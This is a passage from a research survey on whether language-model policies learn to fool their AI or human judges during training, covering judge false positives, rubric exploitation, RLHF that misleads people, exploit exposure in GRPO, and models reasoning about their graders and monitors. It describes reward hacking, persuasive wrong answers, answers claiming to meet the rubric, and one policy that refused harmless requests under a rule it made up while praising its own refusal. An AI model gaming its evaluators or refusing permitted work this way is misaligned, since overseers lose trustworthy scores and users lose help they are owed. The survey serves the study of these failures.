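A gain is more likely to be real if judges outside the loop also see it when they read only the text. *APRES* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) revised the presentation of research papers against an AI reviewer's rubric, and human experts preferred the revised version 79% of the time. Asking the loop's own judge again is much less useful because it may repeat its mistake. In *Reels-RSI* (2026), a study of AI-made explainer videos, the judge preferred the new version on all eight topics in each of three repeats, yet the average score on a fixed rubric hardly changed.

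*AppliedScientist* (Vats, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI system that revised 30 research papers over five rounds and could run new experiments. The reviewer that guided the revisions kept no memory of earlier drafts. On average, it scored each paper's best revision 1.16 points above the original, while an independent AI reviewer scored it 0.65 points above. Picking the best of several noisy scores inflates both figures, and the two reviewers may use the scale differently. Still, the independent reviewer's scores suggest that the papers improved, though the guiding reviewer may have overstated the gain.

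In the same study, the system resolved 128 of 150 weaknesses in execution, such as missing experiments, but only 2 of 18 in the underlying idea. This is the pattern to expect if the revisions improved the work itself, since new experiments can supply missing evidence but can't make an old idea new. If the system had mainly learned to persuade its reviewer, more of the complaints about novelty should have disappeared too.

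If a revision raises the judge's score but makes other parts of the text worse, that suggests the score is inflated. A score for repetition would not detect the missing citations in the papers that Oh and colleagues studied, so someone has to compare the drafts and check whether each edit fixed the cause of the complaint.

To find out whether the critiques cause the improvement, a developer needs a second loop with the same number of revisions but with irrelevant critiques or none. *iFlip* (2026) includes such a control for the task of editing texts to change their category. Random feedback did better than no feedback on three of four tests, in one case raising the success rate from 50.8% to 67.2%.

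## Can a policy learn to persuade a judge from scores alone?

A policy that never reads a critique can still learn to fool its judge. In each experiment below, the policy's only feedback in training was a score or a verdict. Several of the judges also wrote out their reasons, but training discarded them. If visible critiques make gaming worse, they add to the gaming that already occurs with scores alone.

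### Errors that become more convincing

Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, trained Qwen3-4B on grade-school mathematics by self-play. The model wrote four answers to each question, then graded each one without an answer key. Direct preference optimization then made the accepted answers more likely and the rejected ones less likely. The model also explained its grades, but training used only the grades. After two rounds, Zhou tested the model on 1,319 new questions with an exact check that had played no part in training.

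Zhou had the policy answer without reasoning first, which kept its accuracy low. During training, the share of answers the judge approved rose from 71.6% to 93.8%, while the share that were correct fell from 20.9% to 20.2%.

An untrained copy of the judge, tested on a smaller set of questions, had a false-positive rate (the share of wrong answers it accepted) of 65% on the policy's answers from before training and 89% on those from after, so the judge had not simply become more lenient. The wrong answers that were accepted contained arithmetic errors but were neatly laid out and shorter on average than before.

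To find the cause, Zhou repeated the training with a reward for exactly correct answers and kept everything else the same. The gap between the judge's pass rate and the true accuracy hardly changed, and accuracy rose by about three points. So the inflation came from rewarding the judge's verdicts, not from the training algorithm.

When Zhou used Gemma-3-12B as both policy and judge, the policy learned to game the judge in only three of five runs, which were identical except for their random seed. The false-positive rate rose from 54% to between 75% and 82% in those three runs and did not rise in the other two. Whether a policy comes across errors that its judge accepts seems to depend on chance. This fits *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026), which found that how soon a policy exploits a flaw depends on how often it produces the flawed output multiplied by how often the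 judge accepts it.

Selection by a judge can have the same effect without any training. Zhou had Qwen3-1.7B write 16 programs for each of 120 programming problems and judge them itself. With a single program per problem, 27% worked, and the share the judge passed was 20 percentage points higher. When the judge selected the program it rated highest of the 16, the gap grew to 59 points, though the share that worked rose only to 29%.

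### How far the judge can be fooled

The gap between a judge's pass rate and the true accuracy has a simple upper limit. Let a be the policy's accuracy, f the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts and m the share of right answers that it rejects. The judge passes a·(1 − m) + (1 − a)·f of all answers, and subtracting a gives

gap = (1 − a)·f − a·m ≤ 1 − a

Suppose the policy gives 1,000 answers and 200 are right. If the judge accepts 97% of the right answers and 91% of the wrong ones, roughly as in one of Zhou's runs, it passes 194 + 728 = 922. Its pass rate of 92.2% is then 72.2 percentage points above the policy's true accuracy of 20%. A judge that accepted every answer would widen that gap to 80 points, the maximum possible at this accuracy.

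| Policy and task | Accuracy before training | Largest possible gap (points) | Gap after training (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, mathematics without reasoning | 20.9% | 79.1 | 73.5 |
| Qwen3-8B, mathematics without reasoning | 32.0% | 68.0 | 62.0 |
| Qwen3-4B, mathematics with reasoning | 83.6% | 16.4 | 8.6 |
| Qwen3-4B, TruthfulQA (factual questions) | 89.3% | 10.7 | −4.1 |

A judge can't wrongly accept more answers than are wrong. Training may not bring false acceptances anywhere near this limit, but the danger is greatest where the policy makes the most errors. A policy that is nearly always right has few errors to make convincing, and the third row suggests that the same model on the same kind of task is much less exposed when it can reason. Few developers would switch reasoning off as Zhou did, but they do train models on problems the models usually get wrong. Critiques can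 teach the most on those problems, so if a judge supplies the score, the case for critiques is strongest on the tasks with the most room for gaming.

### A judge that answers first

Zhou's standard instructions to the judge already included solving each problem independently. Under stricter instructions to recompute the answer and reject if unsure, the judge still accepted 71.9% of the trained policy's wrong answers.

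Zhou then required the judge to write its own final answer before comparing it with the policy's, and counted the policy's answer as accepted only if the two matched. The policy's answer stayed in the judge's prompt. The false-positive rate fell to 1.2%. The judge's own answers were right 97% of the time, so it had been able to do the calculations, but apparently it didn't do them properly when it could approve a plausible solution instead.

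The two versions differ in more than the order of the steps. The stricter prompt left the final decision to the judge, whereas the commit-first rule allowed acceptance only if the answers matched. Some of the improvement may therefore come from enforcing the rule. But Zhou has a second argument that the original judge wasn't working independently. A judge that finds its own answer independently can accept a wrong one only by making the same mistake, so its false-positive rate can't exceed its own error rate. This judge got about 7% of the problems wrong when it solved them without seeing the policy's answers. A false-positive rate ten times as high means the policy's answer was influencing the judge.

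The remedy also worked when it supplied the reward in training. The judge solved each problem without seeing the policy's answer, and it accepted none of about 380 wrong answers across three runs. In this experiment, the better judge prevented gaming, but the policy's accuracy in mathematics stayed about the same.

A judge that answers first can compare the policy's answer with its own, but this works only if the judge can solve the problem. On the programming problems, committing to a solution first cut the gap from 38 to 23 points for an 8-billion-parameter judge, but raised it from 59 to 64 points for the 1.7-billion-parameter one, whose own solutions were mostly wrong. The method also requires good answers to resemble each other. Two good essays on the same question may have hardly a sentence in common, so a judge gains little from writing its own essay first.

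### Would a different judge have noticed?

If the policy had learned only one judge's quirks, other judges should have rejected its errors. Zhou had several models grade the same answers. The table shows the share of wrong answers each model accepted in one run.

| Judge | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, the policy's own judge | 65.1% | 90.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 58.5% | 83.3% |
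| Qwen3-14B | 56.9% | 76.6% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76.4% | 91.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.0% | 56.8% |
| Qwen3-4B, Gemma and Llama unanimously | 43.8% | 55.2% |

The false-positive rate rose by 20 to 26 points for the Qwen judges, 15 for Gemma and 9 for Llama. Some of the persuasion therefore seems specific to the Qwen family, but much of it also worked on Gemma and Llama, which had no part in the training.

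Using all three judges as the reward made the policy's wrong answers harder to catch. 73% of them got past all three judges, up from 41%, and Qwen3-14B, which wasn't part of the reward, accepted 85%, up from 56%. Training against several judges at once favors errors that look right to judges in general.

In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) trained two models of 7 to 8 billion parameters to answer short factual questions or say "I don't know". On the training questions, a judge rewarded its own student's wrong answers 34 points more often than other judges did. On new questions, the difference was only 3 points. The students had memorised which wrong answers earned a reward, which didn't help them on questions they hadn't seen.

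The results probably differ because the studies used different kinds of answer. Yue and Vance's students replied in a few words without an explanation, which leaves almost no room for persuasion. Zhou's policy gave a short working with each answer, and a tidy working can make almost any wrong sum look right. Yue and Vance did find that form carries over. When the grader rewarded long answers, the students gave longer answers to new questions in all eight runs. This fits the earlier inference that a judge's general preferences, such as one for bold summaries, transfer easily.

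### Judges that reason before they score

A judge that reasons at length might be harder to fool. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, using general requests such as essays and advice. Their gold judge, a large OpenAI model called gpt-oss-120b, scored answers from 0 to 9. They trained smaller Qwen3 models to reproduce its scores. Some of these judges gave only a number. Others first learned to imitate the gold judge's reasoning, and the 8-billion-parameter version wrote nearly 1,000 tokens of reasoning per answer. They then trained three policies against these judges for up to 1,200 steps, showing the policies only the scores.

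Policies trained against judges that gave only a number showed ordinary reward hacking. Most reached the top training score of 9, while their score from the gold judge rose at first and then collapsed. A larger judge delayed the collapse but did not prevent it.

With the reasoning judges, the gold score rose slowly until somewhere between steps 700 and 1,000, then quickly. But when Liu and colleagues read the answers of the Llama-3.1-8B policy, they found that it had stopped doing what users asked. It refused harmless requests, cited a rule it had made up to forbid them, and added an assessment praising its own refusal. This pattern appeared consistently in the 100 answers they inspected. The usual test for hacking, which relies on a gold judge, would have counted this as a success. The researchers rewrote the gold judge's instructions several times to warn against the pattern, but the judge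 still gave these answers high scores.

The deception also worked on a well-known public benchmark. In the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, where GPT-4.1 compares two models' answers, this policy beat Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time and ranked above Gemini 2.5 and o4-mini, which are far more capable models. It scored only 39% on the benchmark's harder prompts, but a policy trained with a reasoning judge that compares pairs of answers scored 86% there, also by deception. The two Qwen policies did much worse on the benchmark, so the outcome depends on the policy as well as the judge.

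One comparison suggests why the gold judge was fooled. When Liu and colleagues trained reasoning judges without teaching them to imitate the gold judge's reasoning, the policies went back to ordinary hacking, scoring high with the training judges and low with the gold judge. A judge that copies another's reasoning may well copy its weaknesses too, in which case whatever fools one will fool the other. The gold judge was stronger than the training judges but not independent of them. GPT-4.1 had no part in the training, although it comes from the same developer as gpt-oss-120b.

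Testing the judges on a fixed set of answers would not have revealed any of this. On a scale where 100 is perfect agreement with the gold judge, the best reasoning judge scored 89.3. A 14-billion-parameter judge that gave only a number scored 87.8, or 89.7 when it also had a rubric written by the gold judge. The policy trained against the judge with the rubric still ended in ordinary hacking, even though that judge agreed with the gold judge slightly more than the best reasoning judge did. The fixed answers came from models that were not optimized to exploit the judge, whereas a policy in training keeps searching until it finds answers that the judge gets wrong.

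### Misapplied rubrics and incomplete ones

A rubric divides the judgment into small questions, which should leave less room for a general impression. Mahmoud and colleagues distinguished two ways a rubric can still fail. The judge may credit a criterion that the answer doesn't meet, or it may correctly apply a rubric that leaves out something important.

To measure the first, they trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and science questions with one of two judges. GPT-4o-mini was the weak one, and gpt-oss-120b, the gold judge in the previous experiment, was the strong one. Every 25 steps, they listed the criteria that the training judge had newly begun to credit and had three stronger models check them. Their exploitation rate is

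weight of new credits that all three models reject / weight of all new credits

With the weak judge, this rate rose during training from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions, so late in training most of the apparent new progress came from the judge's mistakes. With the strong judge, the rate stayed between 15% and 28% and showed no upward trend. Policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters exploited the weak judge about as much as the small one did.

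Results on HealthBench, a separate medical test with rubrics written by doctors, confirmed that the policy itself got worse. The model trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450, while the one trained with the strong judge kept its gains.

The judges' mistakes were mostly ordinary. Suppose a criterion requires an answer to name a drug's side effects and explain when to see a doctor. A judge might give full credit for the side effects alone, assume that the advice about the doctor was implied, or accept a general remark about safety instead. These three kinds of mistake were about equally common, and their proportions hardly changed during training. The weak judge made about seven times as many mistakes as the strong one, but in nearly the same proportions. A stronger judge therefore seems to make fewer mistakes that the policy can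 exploit, without eliminating any particular kind.

A better judge does much less about a rubric with gaps. The reversal described earlier, in which judges preferred the trained model only when they had the rubric, occurred even with the strong training judge. The three stronger models chose the trained model on 85.8% of medical prompts with the rubric and the untrained one on 78.4% without it. Their ratings without the rubric, from 1 to 7, show what had changed:

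| Quality | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The rubrics gave 90.2% of their weight to things an answer should include and only 8.6% to being correct or avoiding faults. Listing facts that a good answer mentions is easier than listing every way an answer could be wrong. The policy's answers grew from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters and made more claims, including more false ones. Mahmoud and colleagues call the link between the rubrics' imbalance and these changes a correlation, since they did no training with rebalanced rubrics. If they are right about the cause, a judge writing critiques from such a rubric would nearly always tell the policy to add something, even if it applied every criterion correctly.

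### Human judges

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) provides the best-known evidence that training can teach a model to persuade people. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) usually trains a policy against a reward model that imitates human ratings. In one of the paper's two tasks, the policy read a long story, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote short programs. People then had three minutes to judge each argument and ten to judge each program, and they earned more when they judged correctly.

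Training raised the share of answers people approved by 6 to 14 percentage points but hardly made the answers more accurate. The table shows how often people approved wrong answers.

| Task | Reward in training | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Story questions | Reward model built for this task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Story questions | Reward model of general preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | Passing the two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

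The trained model's invented evidence was more believable, and its arguments contained fewer contradictions. Its faulty programs were harder to read but passed the simple tests that people wrote to check them. When Wen and colleagues rewarded the model for true correctness as a control, it became more accurate, and its remaining errors misled people far less often.

*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, a 2026 ICLR Blogposts re-examination of the code, attributed much of this to the experimental setup. The reward model for the story questions was never given the story, so it could reward only how an argument sounded, not whether the answer was right. The policy received roughly the first 480 tokens of stories that average about 5,000. In 86% to 88% of cases, that excerpt didn't contain enough to answer the question, so the policy could hardly learn to answer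 correctly.

The researchers reran the version with general preferences. This time they used a newer policy model, gave the full story to both it and the reward model, and had the policy reason before it answered. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% and the hacking disappeared. They then cut the stories again but kept the other changes. Accuracy stayed near chance, as they expected, but the hacking didn't return. The missing text explains why the original policy couldn't improve, but it may not be the whole reason the policy began to hack its reward.

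The re-examination covers one of the three settings and didn't repeat the tests with people. Its authors accept the general claim that optimising for human approval creates an incentive to mislead. Wen and colleagues told them that the limited information was deliberate, because real evaluators can't check everything either. That is true of some evaluators, but the original paper didn't mention this choice. The programming result is less doubtful, since only about a third of the problem statements were cut short, but a tight limit on program length may have encouraged the dense code that people found hard to read.

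In both Zhou's main experiment and the story questions, the setup made it hard for the policy to earn its reward honestly, and most of the gaming went away when the policy could reason or read the whole story. But this difficulty can't explain every case, because Liu and colleagues and Mahmoud and colleagues trained policies that didn't face it and still gamed their judges.

### What a judge gives away in its verdicts

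Withholding critiques, then, does not prevent gaming. Scores alone can also convey the judge's opinions to the policy, as another of Yue and Vance's experiments shows. Their students earned 1 for an answer the judge accepted, 0 for one it rejected and 0.5 for "I don't know". To discourage guessing, the researchers set one judge to accept only the 35% of answers it was most confident about. This judge happened to be slightly less confident about countries that no longer exist. Of the 750 training questions, the Llama student correctly answered twelve about the capitals of such countries, and the judge rejected eleven of those answers.

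On new questions, the student then answered "I don't know" for 98% of the former capitals it had answered correctly before training, including Rome for the Roman Empire. It still gave the capital of Kazakhstan. When the researchers blocked the words "I don't know", it correctly named 94% of the capitals it had been refusing to give, so training hadn't erased that knowledge.

To check the cause, Yue and Vance took a more lenient grader and changed only its twelve verdicts. The student refused 5% of the former capitals it had known when all twelve were accepted, and 90% when all twelve were rejected. From twelve verdicts and no explanation, it had turned a mild doubt into a rule, refusing even most of the former capitals that its judges would have accepted.

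A panel of judges wouldn't have helped much, because judges from different developers had the same doubt. With a majority vote of five judges, set to be equally strict, the two students still lost 85% and 95% of these capitals. The usual measurements wouldn't have revealed the problem either, because the student's overall accuracy and overall rate of "I don't know" were about what an equally strict grader with random errors would have produced.

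Scores leave out much of what words can convey. When Mahmoud and colleagues put each question's rubric into the untrained medical model's prompt, its answers earned 0.75 out of 1 from the three stronger models. The policy trained on the weak judge's scores, which never saw a rubric, peaked at 0.38. Most of that difference probably comes from task information, because the criteria often state the facts a good answer needs. But the rubrics also listed the disclaimers and stylistic features that would earn points.

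## Would seeing critiques make gaming faster or slower?

No published experiment seems to train the same policy against the same judge, first with the critiques hidden and then with them visible. But we have a good account of how policies come across a judge's weak points when they see only scores, and a few experiments in other settings vary the judge's words.

### How often a policy meets a loophole

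Lyu and colleagues tried to predict which of a judge's flaws a policy will exploit first. They trained a policy, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, on mathematics problems with GRPO. Its only reward was the verdict of a judge that compared its answer with the correct one. Some judges accept a lone "{", the words "Thought process:" or a bare claim that the answer is right, even with the correct answer in the prompt. The researchers studied 14 such patterns.

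Training can reinforce a pattern only if the policy produces it and the judge accepts it, so the measure multiplies three numbers:

exposure = answers per training step × share of answers showing the pattern × judge's false-positive rate for the pattern

This is the number of rewards per step that the pattern would earn at the start of training.

On its own, the policy produced these patterns in only 19 of 174,760 answers. At that rate, the exposure would have stayed below 0.03 even if the judge had accepted all of them. The researchers therefore fine-tuned the policy first, on 2,000 of its own correct answers with some replaced by the patterns. Each pattern made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the examples, and the researchers rotated these shares across three starting policies so that a pattern's frequency didn't depend on how readily the judges accepted it.

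The 36 main runs used seven judges and 300 training steps, with 256 answers per step. A run counted as exploited if the share of wrong answers that showed one pattern and passed the judge rose by at least five percentage points and stayed there at the next check. In all 12 runs where this happened, the pattern the policy exploited first had the highest exposure. That pattern had the highest false-positive rate in only 6 of these runs and the highest frequency in only 2. Six further runs contained two patterns each, chosen so that one had the higher exposure and the other had either the higher frequency or the higher false-positive rate. In all six, the policy exploited the pattern with the higher exposure first.

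Suppose a policy sometimes supports a wrong answer with an invented source, and the judge accepts 60% of those answers.

| Share of answers with an invented source | Exposure |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 256 × 0.001 × 0.6 = 0.15 |
| 2% | 256 × 0.02 × 0.6 = 3.07 |

In the main runs, exploitation occurred at exposures as low as 1.92 rewarded exploits per step, or about one in every 133 answers. At 0.15, the invented source earns a reward once every six or seven steps, and the policy would probably not learn to use it within 300 steps. At 3.07 it probably would, if the prompts are hard. The time to exploitation was roughly inversely proportional to exposure, and the researchers' fitted curve would put the start at about step 90 for an exposure of 3.07. The 1.92 figure comes from one small policy and short runs, so it isn't a general safety limit.

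### Why exploitation needed hard prompts

All the exploitation occurred on problems that the original policy had solved once or twice in eight attempts. None occurred on problems it had solved five to seven times, even at exposures as high as 9.4.

The way GRPO computes advantages probably explains much of this. If the judge accepts a share p of a group of eight answers, each accepted answer gets the advantage

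A = √(7(1 − p) / (8p))

In a group of eight answers, an exploit that is the only answer the judge accepts gets an advantage of +2.47. If the judge accepts six of the eight, each accepted answer gets only +0.54. Early in training, the judges that proved vulnerable accepted about a fifth of the answers to hard problems and nearly two thirds of the answers to easy ones.

An exploit also has to beat the average answer. If the judge accepts it with probability f, the average push it gets from training is proportional to

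(f − p) / √(p(1 − p))

which is zero when f equals p. In one run, exposure pointed to a pattern that the judge accepted 30% of the time, but the judge accepted 26% of all answers, and the pattern never took hold.

### What a critique could change

Lyu and colleagues used fine-tuning to make exploits more frequent, and their policy never saw a critique. All the claims about critiques in this part are therefore inferences.

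A critique that reveals what the judge rewards could make an exploit more common, much as fine-tuning did. Suppose a judge keeps writing that answers would be more convincing with a source. A policy that reads this will add sources to its revisions and invent some of them. If training then makes those revisions more likely as first attempts, invented sources could go from 0.1% of answers to 2% without the policy having to find the exploit by chance. The effect should be largest for rare exploits, because one that already appears in 40% of answers can become at most two and a half times as common. Huang and colleagues warn that methods like theirs could make models better at producing persuasive content.

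The fine-tuning results give this some support. None of the patterns at the lowest dose took hold in the 24 runs with the main four judges, compared with 2 of 112 at the middle dose and 7 of 112 at the highest. But the trend narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.056).

A critique that names real errors would have the opposite effect. The policy would solve more problems properly and the judge would accept more of its ordinary answers, so each exploit would gain less. On the hard puzzles that Song and colleagues used, training on critiques made correct first attempts far more common. The next table combines the two effects for an exploit that the judge accepts 60% of the time. The last column is the exploit's frequency multiplied by its average push, scaled so that the first row is 1.

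| Share of answers with the exploit | Share of all answers the judge accepts | Total push towards the exploit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 20% | 1 |
| 2% | 20% | 20 |
| 2% | 50% | 4 |
| 2% | 60% | 0 |

If critiques made the exploit 20 times as common and taught the policy nothing else, training would push the policy towards the exploit 20 times as strongly. If they also raised the judge's acceptance rate to 50%, the push would still be four times as strong as without critiques. At an acceptance rate of 60%, training would stop favouring the exploit.

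In the main runs, exploitation began after the winning patterns had earned only 234 to 804 rewards. If a policy learns a judge's stated preferences in its first few dozen steps but takes hundreds to improve at the task, the exploit may be well established before its advantage shrinks. This seems likely for essays and advice, where a judge's preferences recur but factual errors mostly don't. In mathematics, with a critic that finds real mistakes, the policy has a better chance of improving at the task before it learns the exploit.

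Critiques might also help a policy that is already gaming to find a more successful exploit. In six of the runs, including some of the extra ones, a second pattern took hold after the first, and each time the judge accepted the second more often. A policy that can read why some of its exploits failed might make that switch sooner.

### The starting mix of right answers and accepted errors

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, analyse how gaming grows once it has begun. Their judge accepts every correct answer and also some wrong ones. Let p be the share of answers it accepts and h the share of those accepted answers that are wrong. The reward is then p, while the share of correct answers is p(1 − h). If p rises from 40% to 80% while h rises from 30% to 70%, the reward doubles, but correct answers fall from 28% to 24%. In general, correctness falls whenever

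p × (growth rate of h) > (1 − h) × (growth rate of p)

Two effects determine h. The first always favours the errors and gets stronger as they become more common, because accepted errors contribute to each update in proportion to their share. The second can help or hurt them. Suppose good answers tend to be longer than rejected ones, and accepted errors are longer still. An update that favours length will then help the errors most. If accepted errors are instead shorter than good answers, the same update works against them.

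In a simulation with a very simple policy, the starting value of h, the share of accepted answers that are wrong, determined the outcome. When h started at 10%, reward and correctness both rose. At 30%, correctness rose and then fell. At 50%, correctness fell from the beginning.

The researchers found a similar decline in a small language model, Qwen2-0.5B, which had to replace the digits in a sequence according to given rules. The judge checked only the last two digits, and each prompt contained a hint with the right ending and a wrong beginning. The model started from an equal mixture of correct answers and wrong answers that the judge accepted. By the end of GRPO training, the judge accepted 99.4% of the model's answers to new prompts, but only 2.2% were correct.

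If real training behaves like this, a modest early effect of critiques could become large later. Critiques that mostly correct mistakes might move a run from the 30% case towards the 10% case, while critiques that mostly reveal the judge's preferences might move it towards 50%. This too is inference, since the analysis does not include critiques.

Moya and colleagues also prove that the record of such a training run can't show which accepted answers are wrong, because the prompts, answers and verdicts would be the same if all the accepted answers were right. The argument seems to extend to critiques that a judge writes from the prompt and the answer alone, since the judge would write the same words in both cases. Such critiques may still be useful in practice, but they can't guarantee that gaming will be detected.

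Information from outside the judge can solve this problem. The researchers checked some of the accepted answers against the truth and added a correction to each update. The correction made the errors they found less likely without changing the trend in the overall acceptance rate, so correct answers became more likely by the same amount. When they checked every accepted answer, 97.2% of the model's final answers were correct, compared with 95.2% when they checked a random quarter.

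### How much room is there for critiques to speed things up?

Visible critiques can't speed up gaming much if it is already almost immediate without them. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) measured how quickly gaming develops when policies receive only scores. The policies, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, solved grade-school mathematics problems. The judges had between 0.6 and 8 billion parameters and were not given the correct answers. The measure was how far each judge's false-positive rate had moved from its starting value towards 100%.

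In the study, the better a judge was at telling right answers from wrong ones, the less badly the policy tended to end up fooling it, with a rank correlation of −0.69 across 12 pairings of judge and policy. The judge's lead over the policy in capability was a weaker predictor, with a correlation of −0.30.

Two planned comparisons of speed went against the gap explanation. In one, a 3-billion-parameter judge had a larger lead over its policy than a 7-billion-parameter judge had over a larger policy, but the smaller judge's false-positive rate got halfway to 100% by about step 26, while the larger judge's took about 90 steps. Still, Wang concludes that 12 pairings are too few to separate the explanations statistically. Judges of similar size also differed a lot, with false-positive rates among those with 7 to 8 billion parameters levelling off anywhere from 37% to 85% of the way to 100%.

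The undetected errors were ordinary. In one case, the policy had to add up the pictures that three children drew. It set out every step properly but then wrote 5 + 8 + 28 = 31 instead of 41, and the 7-billion-parameter judge accepted it.

Errors like this are common from the start. The smaller policy got about 78% of its 64 answers per step wrong, and the 1.5-billion-parameter judge initially accepted 45% of wrong answers, or about 22 per step. By step 19, that judge was halfway to accepting everything. Critiques could hardly have helped the policy find the weakness much sooner, and the policy wouldn't learn much from the critiques of a judge that misses so many errors. With the 7-billion-parameter judge, the same calculation gives about 8 accepted errors per step, and three of the four runs ended before reaching the halfway point. So critiques could make the most difference, for better or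 worse, when the judge is fairly good.

### The nearest experiments

*LLM-as-a-Judge Scores Are Unreliable Optimization Signals in Closed-Loop Table Recognition* (Kim, 2026) tested the content of critiques against an exact measure, though in a revision loop that changed no weights. A Gemini model converted pictures of tables into web code. The same model then judged the result, listed the errors it saw, and rewrote the table, repeating this seven times. A formula scored each version from 0 to 1 by comparing it with the correct table. In the control, the model received its previous version and a general request to improve it, but no list of errors.

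Across the 99 tables that both loops completed, quality fell by an average of 0.012 both with and without critiques. The critiques made the model edit the table more often. It left the table unchanged in 54% of rounds with critiques and 84% without. More tables improved with critiques (25 against 17), but more also got worse (40 against 34).

A check of 48 of the judge's remarks suggests why the effects cancelled out. When the model acted on a correct remark, the table improved in 11 of 12 cases. When it acted on a remark that conflicted with the correct table, the table got worse in 13 of 16. These counts use a model's labels for the remarks. With Kim's own labels, they were 7 of 8 and 13 of 20. Most of the conflicting remarks expressed a layout preference, such as stretching a section label across the full width of the table, rather than inventing an error. The critiques mixed task information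 with grader information, and the grader information undid the benefit of the task information.

The result has limits as evidence about training. The model earned no reward for following a remark, so it could not learn which remarks led to higher reward. The average loss also did not recur when Kim later reran the loop without critiques.

In *OPD Before RL*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) did train weights, but with rubrics instead of critiques. Their students first learned from a larger teacher that could read each question's rubric. One student imitated complete answers written by the teacher, while the other wrote its own answers and learned by on-policy distillation. Both then trained with GRPO on a judge's rubric scores.

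On science questions, after 600 steps of GRPO, 75.2% of the answers from the student that had imitated whole answers contained phrases about the rubric or about their own correctness, structure or length, compared with 1.7% of the other student's answers. One answer to a physics problem included a claim that it was at least 7,000 words long and met the rubric's criteria, and the judge gave it full marks. When the researchers told the same judge to give no credit for such claims, the first student's average score fell from 0.830 to 0.404, and the second's from 0.894 to 0.889. A different judge with similar instructions gave students trained in the first way 0.68 and 0.82 on the same benchmark, so the size of the fall may depend on the judge or on when the researchers tested the model.

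Exposure is a plausible explanation. Answers that a teacher writes to satisfy a rubric may occasionally mention the rubric. A student that imitates them will start reinforcement learning with that habit, and a judge that rewards the habit will strengthen it. Wang, Shi and colleagues didn't measure this, and their two students also differed in other ways, such as how varied their answers were when GRPO began. Because both teachers read the rubric, the experiment shows that how a judge's criteria reach the policy can matter a great deal. It doesn't show whether the policy would have performed better without those criteria.

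In *Rubric-Guided Self-Distillation*, Rezaei, Mahmoud and colleagues (2026) replaced the judge in training with a self-teacher that read the rubric, and compared this with GRPO on a judge's scores. GPT-5.4, which took no part in training, graded the results. The gains were about equal, at 6.1 and 5.9 percentage points on medical questions and 4.9 and 4.5 on science. But on Qwen2.5-7B, GRPO's answers were about twice as long when each method was at its best. Growing length is a common sign of gaming, so written criteria don't necessarily lead to more gaming than scores do. However, the written criteria replaced the scores in this study, whereas a policy that gets both has a reward to maximize and a description of how to raise it.

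Adding words to scores can also fail to help. *MoMHa* (2026) describes a system that searches for better prompts and code to put around a language model. On a text-classification task, it reports a best accuracy of 41.0% when the search had only scores, 34.9% when it also had written summaries, and 57.0% when it had complete records of each attempt. The likely reason is that the summaries hid which step had failed. This wasn't a test of gaming, but it suggests that a vague critique may teach the policy too little to offset whatever it reveals about the judge.

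### What a direct test would need

A direct test would keep the policy, judge, prompts and number of answers the same and vary only what the policy reads. One group of runs would get scores alone, a second would get scores with critiques of its own answers, and a third would get scores with critiques of other answers. The third group would help separate the effect of learning what the judge generally rewards from the effect of learning about the policy's own mistakes. The judge should score every answer without seeing earlier drafts or critiques, since Pan and colleagues found that a shared history inflates scores.

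Each group would need several runs, because whether a policy starts gaming at all can depend on chance, as it did in Zhou's experiments. The researchers should measure first attempts on new problems rather than rely on training accuracy. In Wang's study, training accuracy rose in 11 of 12 pairings, but in the four that Wang checked, most of the rise came from less random sampling, and the policy's most likely answers showed no detectable improvement.

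Recording the frequency of known exploits and the judge's overall acceptance rate every few steps would show whether critiques affect gaming by spreading exploits or by reducing their reward. The prompts would also have to be hard, because on easy ones both groups might show no gaming, and the comparison would wrongly suggest that visible critiques are harmless.

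## What does a model do when it knows what its grader rewards?

The policies described so far learned particular tricks that they happened to produce and their judges accepted. A policy might instead learn a general habit of working out what its grader rewards and doing that. Any information about the grader would then be useful to it, including what it reads in critiques.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader and adjusts its behaviour to what it believes the grader rewards. The grader can be a reward model in training, a program that marks a test, or a monitor that checks the model's actions in ordinary use.

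A model can earn a lot of reward without being a reward-seeker. OpenAI trained an agent to play a boat-racing game, and it learned to circle endlessly and crash into targets for points instead of finishing the race. That was reward hacking, but the agent had no concept of a grader. The same may be true of a language model that adds headings to everything because training reinforced them. If the grader stopped rewarding headings, this model would keep adding them until further training broke the habit, whereas a reward-seeker would stop as soon as it learned of the change.

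Some models write openly about their graders. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (OpenAI, 2026), Schoen and Nitishinskaya examined checkpoints (saved versions) of the model o3 from a stage of reinforcement learning before any safety training. As this stage went on, the model reasoned more about how someone might score or monitor its work, and it searched its surroundings for a grader more often. Successful reward hacking stayed very rare throughout, so a model can apparently start doing this without having often been rewarded for cheating.

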